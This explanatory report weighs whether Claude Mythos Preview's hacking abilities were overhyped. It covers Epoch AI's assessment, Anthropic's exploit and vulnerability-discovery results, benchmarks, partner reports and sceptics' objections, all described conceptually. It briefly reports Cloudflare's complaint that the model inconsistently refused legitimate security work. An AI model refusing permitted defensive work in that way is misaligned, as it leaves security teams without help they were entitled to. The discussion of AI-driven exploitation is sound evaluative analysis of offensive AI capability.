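# Are the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview overhyped? Epoch AI's assessment and the evidence

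## What Epoch asked and what it concluded

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model from the American AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, the company declined to make it generally available, mainly because of how well it could hack. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating, or at least that the alarm was out of proportion.

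On 11 June 2026, four authors at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, addressed the dispute in an essay, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* They concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in turning known weaknesses into working attacks. They could not establish from the public evidence how much better it was than earlier models at finding weaknesses on the same budget. Overall, they thought the capabilities were more than hype.

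### The model and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train specifically for hacking. Anthropic's own account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), attributes its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic began using a first early version internally on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), the long report on safety and capabilities released with the announcement. Anthropic wrote there that it withheld the model largely because of its cyber skills, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on catastrophic risk, had not required it to do so. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold to check the decision against.

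Anthropic reasoned that the same skill helps both people who repair software and people who attack it, and that other AI developers would soon have it too. Anthropic intended Project Glasswing to give the repairers a head start. The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software.

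Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

IBM announced in May that it had joined Glasswing, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a Queen Mary University of London study of the programme's effects. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries with little presence in the first group. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200.

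Mosk notes that firms from China and Russia could never take part, because of restrictions older than the model. Independent researchers who search other companies' software for bounties could not take part either. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that existing members would move into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which offers vetted security professionals three levels of access to its models.

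### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The central claim in Anthropic's announcement is that "Claude Mythos Preview demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", which are vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Vulnerability discovery means finding weaknesses in software that someone could misuse. Exploit development means turning a known vulnerability into an exploit, a working way to make the software do something forbidden. An attacker who starts from nothing needs both skills, but a model could improve greatly at one and barely at the other, so evidence of a leap in one is not evidence of a leap in the other.

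A program that asks for a user name might reserve space in memory, called a buffer, for eight characters. If the programmer forgot to check the input's length, a twelve-character name runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever the program stored next to it. *Secure by Design Alert*, written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, says such a buffer overflow can have results ranging from corrupted data and crashes to unauthorised code execution. Someone who notices the missing check while reading the code has discovered a vulnerability but has not yet broken into anything.

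An overlong name typed at random will probably just crash the program. An attacker usually wants more than a crash, and has to choose the extra characters so precisely that the overwritten memory changes what the program does next. Attackers most want arbitrary code execution, which means they can run any code they like on the target. Modern systems make this harder by shuffling the layout of memory, so that an attacker cannot know what is where, and by placing guard values beside buffers to reveal an overflow before it does harm. Many real flaws never lead to an exploit that gets past these defences, and getting past them is most of the work in exploit development.

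Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old buffer overflow in FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on many servers. Mythos Preview found it and built an exploit with no human help after the initial request. The exploit gave anyone on the internet complete control of an affected server without logging in. An independent security company had shown that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, even within one model. Mythos Preview also found a memory flaw in the software that cloud providers use to keep customers apart on shared machines, but it failed to produce a working exploit.

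They also reinforce each other. In the FreeBSD case, someone reading the source code might have assumed that guard values would stop the attack, and only the working exploit proved that they did not. A model that can test suspected vulnerabilities this way should report fewer false positives (vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real).

The FreeBSD flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers. Security researchers also use the term for a flaw that attackers are exploiting before a fix exists, and Mosk uses it for flaws already under attack when they become public. Once someone discloses a flaw, it normally gets a CVE, an entry in the public international register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each entry gives a standard identifier, the publication date, the affected vendor and a measure of severity, and usually names the finder. The register includes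 only disclosed flaws, which are fewer than the flaws people find.

### The essay and its evidence

Timothée Chauvin, Alexander Barry, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho wrote the essay for *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter. Epoch describes the newsletter's posts as shorter and more opinionated than its formal reports and papers. They reflect their authors' views, which Epoch does not necessarily endorse.

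The essay appeared two days after Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, and Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model open to the general public. Only Fable 5 carried safety classifiers, filters meant to catch dangerous uses, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*; Mythos 5 went first to selected Glasswing partners. Most of the four authors' evidence concerned Mythos Preview, but they expected their conclusions to hold for Mythos 5 as well, since it scored only modestly higher in Anthropic's own tests.

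Epoch AI collected existing results instead of testing the model itself, and asked the makers of particular tests a few questions. It drew on benchmark scores, counts of CVEs, and accounts from companies and software maintainers who had used the model. Several of those companies had free credits from Anthropic, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as neutral.

Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development. Many consist of capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking exercises that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag". A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion because it simulates a network in which an attack takes many linked steps. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a range of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network, and estimates it would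 take a person 20 hours. The institute's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

Scores depend on how many attempts a model gets. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on one attempt has about a 72 percent chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹²). OpenAI reports its capture-the-flag results using twelve attempts, so they are not directly comparable to pass@1 results from elsewhere.

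A benchmark also stops being informative when it is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the achievable maximum that it no longer separates them. That maximum can be below 100 percent because some tasks contain mistakes or omit information the model needs. Epoch AI found that roughly 5 percent of the descriptions in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, were too vague, so it treated 95 percent as a perfect score. It suspected that even this correction was too small. Epoch AI built the Cyber-ECI, an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score per model, to compare models across tests of such different difficulty.

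Results also depend on which version of Mythos Preview was tested. Public comparisons have used two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The early version was a weaker internal checkpoint. The April version is the one Glasswing participants received on 7 April, and it is what Epoch means by an unqualified "Mythos Preview". In its first published evaluation, the AI Security Institute reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range focused on industrial systems. Epoch cites a later result from the institute in which the April version completed it in three of ten attempts. Some comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to match Mythos Preview used the early version.

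### The verdict

Epoch is most confident about exploit development, where it calls Mythos Preview clearly a large improvement, much better than GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on Epoch's index. In Anthropic's own experiments, Mythos Preview often achieved arbitrary code execution, even with little information about the vulnerability, whereas earlier models rarely could.

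They were much less sure about its advantage in finding vulnerabilities. They judged Mythos Preview very capable, perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher, but they thought earlier models were already very good. One company had reported that even small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The authors also knew of no unsaturated benchmark that isolates finding vulnerabilities in source code, so they had to rely on the results of companies using the model, including a steep rise in CVEs from Glasswing participants and other large organisations.

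That evidence does not account for how much was spent. A company that spends a hundred times more on searching its code will find more flaws, and it might have found many of them with last year's model. A fair comparison would spend the same amount on each model, which Glasswing did not do. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times over OpenBSD, another operating system, for less than $20,000, and got several dozen findings. At that rate, $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 such searches. Participants did not necessarily pay for their credits, as Epoch points out, so the true size of the spending is hard to state. Epoch's verdict on discovery is therefore about the evidence, and leaves open whether Mythos Preview finds far more flaws per dollar than its predecessors or only a little more.

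Epoch expected the model's practical advantage in finding flaws to come mostly from better reports. It thought the model produced fewer false positives than earlier models and rated the severity of flaws more accurately. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies with access, had noted that the model could chain several minor bugs into one serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix first. Better reports could matter a good deal even if the number of real flaws found per dollar barely changed, because people have to check each report and their time is scarce.

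Finally, Epoch AI wrote that if capabilities like these became widely available, software makers and users would probably have to patch vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Epoch AI does not explain why, but Carlini and colleagues do. Much real-world harm comes from flaws for which a fix exists but many systems have not installed it. An attacker can use the fix to locate the flaw, so unpatched systems are protected by the time it takes to build an exploit. A model that cuts this work from weeks to hours removes most of that protection, even if it never discovers a new flaw.

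When the essay appeared, the public could use only Fable 5, which had filters. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had written that it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. On that estimate, the condition would be met between December 2026 and June 2027.

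## The case that Mythos Preview was a leap

People who regard Mythos Preview as a leap usually start with exploit development, because Anthropic had a recent baseline for it. In March 2026, a month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to last very long. In April, Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview as "in a different league" at exploitation.

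### Exploiting known flaws

The baseline came from Anthropic's work with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic then asked the model to turn such flaws into exploits, and it produced two that worked in several hundred attempts costing about $4,000. Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise with Mythos Preview and counted 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, the model gained control of a register, a storage slot in the processor, which goes a long way towards arbitrary code execution but does not achieve it.

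According to Anthropic's system card, the model received 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, all from flaws that Mozilla had since fixed. It had five attempts at each category, 250 in all. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which code on a web page should never be able to do. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs such code, inside a program imitating one of the browser's processes. Anthropic left out some defences, including the process sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. None of the 181 exploits would have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

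The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview remains when both models take the same test. The figures 2 and 181 do not come from one controlled comparison, because Anthropic gave only a rough number of attempts for the first run and turned the exercise into a standard test afterwards. But the system card also includes results for Opus 4.6 on the standard test. *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the card's charts, gives full code execution in 0.8 percent of attempts for Opus 4.6 and 72.4 percent for Mythos Preview, or 2 and 181 out of 250.

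Price does not explain it either. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his AI newsletter (*Claude Mythos #3*, 2026) that Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much as those of Opus 4.6. If both models use a similar number of tokens per attempt, the price of one Mythos Preview attempt buys five with Opus 4.6. Five attempts with a 0.8 percent chance each would produce at least one success only about 4 percent of the time.

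Almost all of the 181 successes, however, relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and ran the test again, Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell to 4.4 percent, while Opus 4.6 had no full successes. Overall, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The 181 figure is therefore a measure of how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit a good opportunity, and is little evidence of how many different bugs it could exploit. That reliability still matters a great deal, because an attacker may need only one way in.

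In a few transcripts that Anthropic read, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model, seemed to recognise the same two bugs as promising but could not turn them into anything useful. It did slightly better when those bugs were removed and it had to look elsewhere.

Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, each giving an ordinary user complete control of the machine. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The model may have memorized published solutions to these old flaws, and in a few cases it did refer to one. Carlini and colleagues doubted that memory explained the results, because the model had written equally sophisticated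 exploits for previously unknown flaws.

Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans, the kernel's layers of defence had kept it from exploiting any of them remotely.

In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated Anthropic's claim of a "step-change", this time with results from two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

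### Finding flaws and exploiting them in one test

In the Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws. In another internal Anthropic test, the model must both find a flaw and do as much damage with it as possible. The test covers about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes (fuzzing). The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into this software. Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on five tiers of severity, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5).

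| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

The ten tier 5 results were on ten separate, fully patched targets. Those who see Mythos Preview as a leap emphasise these results because neither earlier model got beyond tier 3. Ten out of 7,000 is still a low rate for a single run.

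The gain was smaller in the lower tiers, where Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as its predecessors. It had the same number of runs, but its tokens were more expensive. With five runs at each entry point, Opus 4.6 might have found many of the crashes it missed. The test therefore supports a leap in exploitation much more strongly than a leap in finding flaws on a fixed budget, and Epoch AI reached the same conclusion.

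### Old flaws in well-tested software

The best-known evidence that Mythos Preview can discover flaws is a small set of very old ones it found. Carlini and colleagues preferred to test with zero-days because descriptions of them cannot be in a model's training data. They also chose software that people had already checked many times, reasoning that the easy flaws would be gone.

The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs firewalls. The flaw was in how the system confirms which pieces of data have arrived. Two small errors, the first normally harmless, combined to let one number pass two checks that no number should be able to pass at once. An attacker could use this to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted connections, but not to take it over. The successful run cost less than $50, though Carlini and colleagues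 add that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed.

Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which most large video services use to read and convert video. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. A specially made video could crash the program and write a few bytes to memory where it should not. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. Finding it and several other important FFmpeg flaws took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

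Only one of the three showcase flaws, the FreeBSD buffer overflow, gave an attacker complete control. Mythos Preview found and exploited it after several hours of scanning hundreds of files. Carlini and colleagues call the exploit relatively straightforward, yet the flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years. This shows the value of checking everything, including code that an expert might skip because they assume someone has already looked at it.

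Nobody helped the model with any of the three after the first request, but people had designed the procedure. They put each program in an isolated environment, had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and started a separate copy on each promising file. A final copy checked whether the reported bug was real and worth attention. People helped more with some of the most alarming browser exploits. Mythos Preview found the flaws and built the first stage alone, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. One resulting web page could give an attacker write access to the core of a visitor's operating system.

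Anthropic reported thousands of other high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. In April, outsiders had to take nearly all of this on trust, because over 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic withheld the details for that reason. It did publish cryptographic hashes of fifteen documents about them. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to check that it is the one Anthropic held in April, but until then nobody can learn the document's contents from the hash.

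### What companies with access reported

On 21 April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified, compared with 22 from the earlier work with Opus 4.6. Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people could find and the model could not, but it also hadn't seen the model find anything that an elite human researcher would have missed.

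Mozilla's more detailed account in May, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high-severity flaw is one that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger. Mozilla usually bases the rating on the type of crash, without requiring a working exploit, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the flaw. Firefox's sandbox prevents most of these flaws from compromising the browser on their own.

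Mozilla made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. About 310 of the April fixes came from Mythos Preview, including some outside Firefox 150. But Mozilla had also built a harness, software that directs many copies of a model to particular files, lets them test suspected flaws, and passes the results to engineers. It developed the harness with Opus 4.6, which had already found an impressive number of unknown flaws, before switching to Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits both better models and better harnesses, and it does not report how much it spent on each model. The April total is therefore strong evidence that the model and harness worked well together, but weaker evidence of how much Mythos Preview added.

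Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, came closer to a direct comparison. It ran Mythos Preview and other leading models through the same harness on more than fifty of its own code repositories. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that the other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs", but would stop after describing an interesting bug and explaining why it mattered. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit and run it to prove that it worked. When an attempt failed, it studied the failure and tried again. Cloudflare considered this a different kind of work from what earlier models did, so it didn't try to score the models against each other.

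The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks made some of the largest claims. Klarich (2026) wrote in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* that the newest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on one's own systems) in less than three weeks. In one example, a model combined two medium-severity flaws and one low-severity flaw into a single critical exploit. On 13 May the company disclosed 75 flaws in its products, more than seven times the usual monthly number according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026).

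It is hard to say how much of that was due to Mythos Preview. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity: May 2026 Update*, the company also used Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it needed several models because each missed things that others found. The 75 flaws also came from a first full scan of more than 130 products, so an ordinary month is a poor baseline.

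Amazon Web Services (AWS) found Mythos Preview "more productive than previous models" at bringing up security findings, even in code that AI tools were already reviewing continuously. AWS published no numbers with that statement.

None of these companies was disinterested. Anthropic was giving Glasswing participants free credits. Palo Alto Networks was also launching a service to protect customers against AI-driven attacks, and AWS sells access to Anthropic's models. Cloudflare's and Mozilla's reports carry more weight than the other two because they include unflattering or checkable details. Cloudflare complained that Mythos Preview was inconsistent in refusing legitimate security work, and Mozilla released the fixes it was counting and made a sample of the bug reports public.

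### Crossing a threshold

One argument for treating Mythos Preview as a turning point is that a model can be on trend and still be the first to reach a level that matters in practice.

Mowshowitz takes roughly this position. He thinks Mythos Preview did not break the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and the model's larger size, but that Anthropic's new ability to make such a large model useful was itself close to a break in the trend. Either way, he thinks AI had crossed a threshold where its hacking skills became "quite scary", and that this made Project Glasswing necessary.

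He also quotes an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought progress had been mostly continuous. Scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, had climbed from 17 to 100 percent over eighteen months. Alexander warned that the wrong measure can make any steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. On a test whose tasks all require an IQ of 120, it will score zero until year twenty, then 100 percent.

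Mowshowitz accepts the logic, but replies that sometimes the tasks above the line are the ones that matter. Exploits fit this description quite well, because an attack usually fails if any one of its steps fails. If an attack has ten independent steps, a model that gets each one right 70 percent of the time will complete the attack about 3 percent of the time, while a model that gets each one right 95 percent of the time will complete it about 60 percent of the time. Real steps are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it matches Cloudflare's observation that earlier models often had the pieces of an exploit but did not finish putting them together.

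Mowshowitz became a little less sure, however, about how dangerous the new level was. In an earlier post, *Claude Mythos: The System Card*, he had written that open access would give attackers a "cornucopia" of zero-day exploits for essentially all software. The AI Security Institute then published its tests, which found a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz concluded from these tests that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems on its own but would probably struggle against strong defences. He called this a reason for a modest reduction in expected danger, only modest because serious attackers would not normally leave the model to work alone.

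Rob Wiblin, who hosts *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, was more divided, putting himself at "50/50" on the question in the title of *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* His main argument for taking the model seriously was that society has to respond to what AI can do in absolute terms, and that the size of the latest improvement matters much less. If people had been underestimating AI hacking and only realized it because of Mythos Preview, they would still need to act. If rival models were just as good, the capabilities would be spreading faster and the case for acting would be stronger. This is a good argument for preparing, but it does not establish that Mythos Preview was a leap, because someone could accept it and still think Anthropic had exaggerated the difference between its new model and the old ones.

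On that narrower question, Wiblin pointed to the Firefox exploits and the OpenBSD flaw, which other models might have found but had not. He also took the published hashes as a sign of Anthropic's confidence, since the company would lose credibility if it could not produce the flaws behind them.

He did withdraw one claim, made in a video released a few days after the announcement, that Mythos Preview was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He had reasoned that the model seemed able to find serious flaws in every major system, as the best state hacking groups can, and that those groups can get into almost any ordinary device if they try hard enough. He later thought iPhones alone might make the claim false, since only the most capable state-level attackers have shown that they can break into them remotely. Anthropic had also not released enough information to confirm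 that the model could completely break into fully updated Windows, Mac or Linux machines. The model might find major flaws in all of them and still be unable to combine enough of those flaws to break in.

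## The case that it was overhyped

Few of the named sceptics thought Mythos Preview was bad at hacking. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, reported that many of his colleagues saw it as "pretty much what was expected". Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. In *Mythos what's the real story*, the security consultancy NCC Group called the model an iterative step in a long history of AI-powered exploitation, while its research director, Andy Davis, called it a genuine step change.

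Part of the disagreement is therefore about which claims were exaggerated. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Someone can find that prediction absurd and still accept Anthropic's Firefox results.

### Other models do as well

On 13 May, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. He added that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good with more scaffolding (supporting software and instructions). On 8 June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it had become common wisdom that Mythos was better than other models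 at finding vulnerabilities, and that this was "just not true".

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that AI models could find and exploit vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview. He cited a 2024 test in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of the known vulnerabilities it was given, and Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 had found over 500 zero-days. On CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent and Mythos Preview 83.1 percent, a difference he called solid incremental progress.

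The GPT-4 result mostly shows that some known flaws are easy to exploit, since Opus 4.6, a far newer model, fully succeeded in under 1 percent of its Firefox attempts. The CyberGym scores look less incremental if one counts failures, which fell by about half. The scores are poor evidence about discovery, because the test describes each flaw to the model in advance. Davi Ottenheimer, who wrote flyingpenguin's sceptical critique *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, calls CyberGym an open-book exam.

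Much of the remaining support for this claim comes from a single experiment with small open-weight models, run by AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. Newport lists its result twice, once from AISLE's Stanislav Fort and once from the chief executive of Hugging Face. A reader pointed out under the post that the chief executive was only passing on AISLE's result. The smaller model Schneier cites and Ottenheimer's main "independent refutation" also come from AISLE. AISLE gave its models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints, so they did not have to find it in a whole program.

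Ottenheimer later found support in a post by Cisco, a Glasswing partner that had run six leading models over 1.8 billion lines of code. Cisco described the model as an accelerant and the harness as the engine, though Ottenheimer criticises the company for not disclosing its method.

A fair test of how well models find flaws would give each one the same harness, the same complete programs without hints, and the same budget. The sceptics would be right if GPT-5.5 or a cheap open-weight model found about as many real flaws as Mythos Preview, with no more false positives. They would be wrong if Mythos Preview found several times as many, or kept finding serious flaws that the others missed even with a larger budget. Exploit development should be tested separately, giving each model the same known flaws and the same number of attempts. Anthropic's best-supported claim would be wrong if GPT-5.5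 produced as many working exploits as Mythos Preview in that test.

### The demonstrations were too easy

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had turned off sandboxing for its test. He considered the result a proof of concept rather than an immediate threat. Newport cited Philo Groves, who noted that the Firefox attack also built on what Opus had already found. Ottenheimer added that Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, and that nearly all the successes depended on two of them.

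These facts are correct, and Anthropic published them itself. They make the test a poor measure of how often Mythos Preview could break into a real browser. But Opus 4.6 did far worse with the same defences missing, so their absence alone cannot explain the gap between the two models.

Ottenheimer also argues that Sonnet 4.6 could pick out the same two bugs, so Mythos Preview is ahead only in "mechanical follow-through". He says human competition teams have had software libraries for that work for a decade. But following through on a known flaw is exploit development. His argument is a good reason not to treat the Firefox test as evidence that Mythos Preview can find bugs, but it does little to weaken the claim about exploits.

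His criticism of the cyber ranges is better supported. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card that the simulated networks lacked active defences and had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Martin compared succeeding against them to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Mythos Preview also found no novel exploits in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

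Even a fully patched FreeBSD server was vulnerable to the model's exploit, because no patch existed for the flaw it used. Ottenheimer therefore went too far in concluding that the model could not compromise a properly patched and configured target.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to repeat the browser test with every defence switched on, and run the models on networks where defenders watch for intruders and respond. If Mythos Preview then did no better than its predecessors, the sceptics would be right that its apparent leap came from the easy test conditions. If it kept a clear lead but rarely broke in, the advance would be real, though the sceptics would still be right that the immediate danger was overstated.

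### Outsiders could not check

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an unnamed friend in cybersecurity who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The friend did not doubt some of the results, but complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear under what conditions the model found the flaws or how much people had helped.

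Ottenheimer made the same complaint in more detail on 13 April. He found that the evidence consisted of three Anthropic documents that cited one another. The claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities appeared in the two announcements, but not in the 244-page system card. The card's section on hacking had no list of CVEs, no false-positive rate, no comparison with existing bug-finding tools and no named outside testers. None of the endorsements from Glasswing partners mentioned a specific bug.

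Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* traced the "thousands" to an extrapolation. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90 percent of them. If the 198 were a random sample, the margin of error for that rate would be about four percentage points. But Anthropic paid the reviewers, and the estimate holds for the other reports only if the 198 were typical of them.

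The AI Security Institute had early access and did run its own tests. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that the US government also had access, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House wanted more by 17 April. This interest shows that officials took the model seriously, but it does not replace published results. Ottenheimer's point about the partners was out of date by 21 April, when Mozilla published its results.

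Anthropic also opened a public ledger of flaws it had disclosed, which let outsiders check individual cases. *Will It Mythos?* (swelljoe, 2026) took nine flaws credited to Mythos, recovered the code from just before each fix, and confirmed with Opus 4.7 that the flaw was there. A ledger entry can prove that a flaw was real, but not how many searches it took to find, how many false alarms came with it, or whether an older model would have found it at the same cost.

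Anthropic also kept most of the flaws secret. Schneier complained in June that almost none had a patch, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was still asking people to trust it. There is good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but Anthropic could publish its spending and false-positive rates without helping an attacker.

The public release of Fable 5 on 9 June gave users little access to its hacking skills. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked high-risk cybersecurity requests and in most cases had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer them. Anyone who tried to test Fable 5 on such requests would mostly have been testing Opus 4.8.

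The sceptics are right that outsiders could not check how many flaws Mythos Preview had found, or at what cost, but others had independently confirmed its ability to hack. The secrecy also limits what the sceptics can claim. Chris Drake, a commenter on Schneier's blog, replied that without the unreleased data Schneier could not yet say that Mythos was no better than other models.

### Publicity and scarce computing power

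Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and Marcus felt that "we were played". After seeing Mythos Preview's results on his own code, Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, concluded in *#Mythos finds a #curl vulnerability* that the hype so far was "primarily marketing".

Anthropic benefited from the publicity. Ottenheimer reports that within six days, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called Wall Street's chief executives together to discuss the model. TechCentral judged that Anthropic's framing had made the threat seem greater and raised the company's stature. Ottenheimer also points out that nearly all of Anthropic's commitment to Glasswing was free use of its own product, so it was paying partners in kind to try something it wanted them to endorse. Tom's Hardware cites a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI withheld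 GPT-2 as too dangerous. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI at the time.

Some people also suspected that Anthropic restricted the model because it could not afford to run it for everyone. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported on 7 May that this accusation was growing louder as Anthropic's services had reliability problems. Anthropic said it had restricted the model purely for safety. The model's high price fits the suspicion, but it could also reflect what customers would pay.

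*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei cited the four-month delay in releasing the model as one of Anthropic's safety decisions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report on his statement, Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but did not open it to the public until June, once it had adequate safeguards against the model's use in cyberattacks. Amodei was answering a critic who had accused Anthropic of caring mainly about winning the race to superintelligence, so his account is hardly neutral.

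The June release is better evidence than anything he said. Anthropic kept blocking hacking requests once it could serve the public, which it would have had little reason to do if it had only been short of computers. This suggests that the safety concern was real. A shortage may still have made caution easier in April, and the public evidence doesn't rule out that both reasons played a part.

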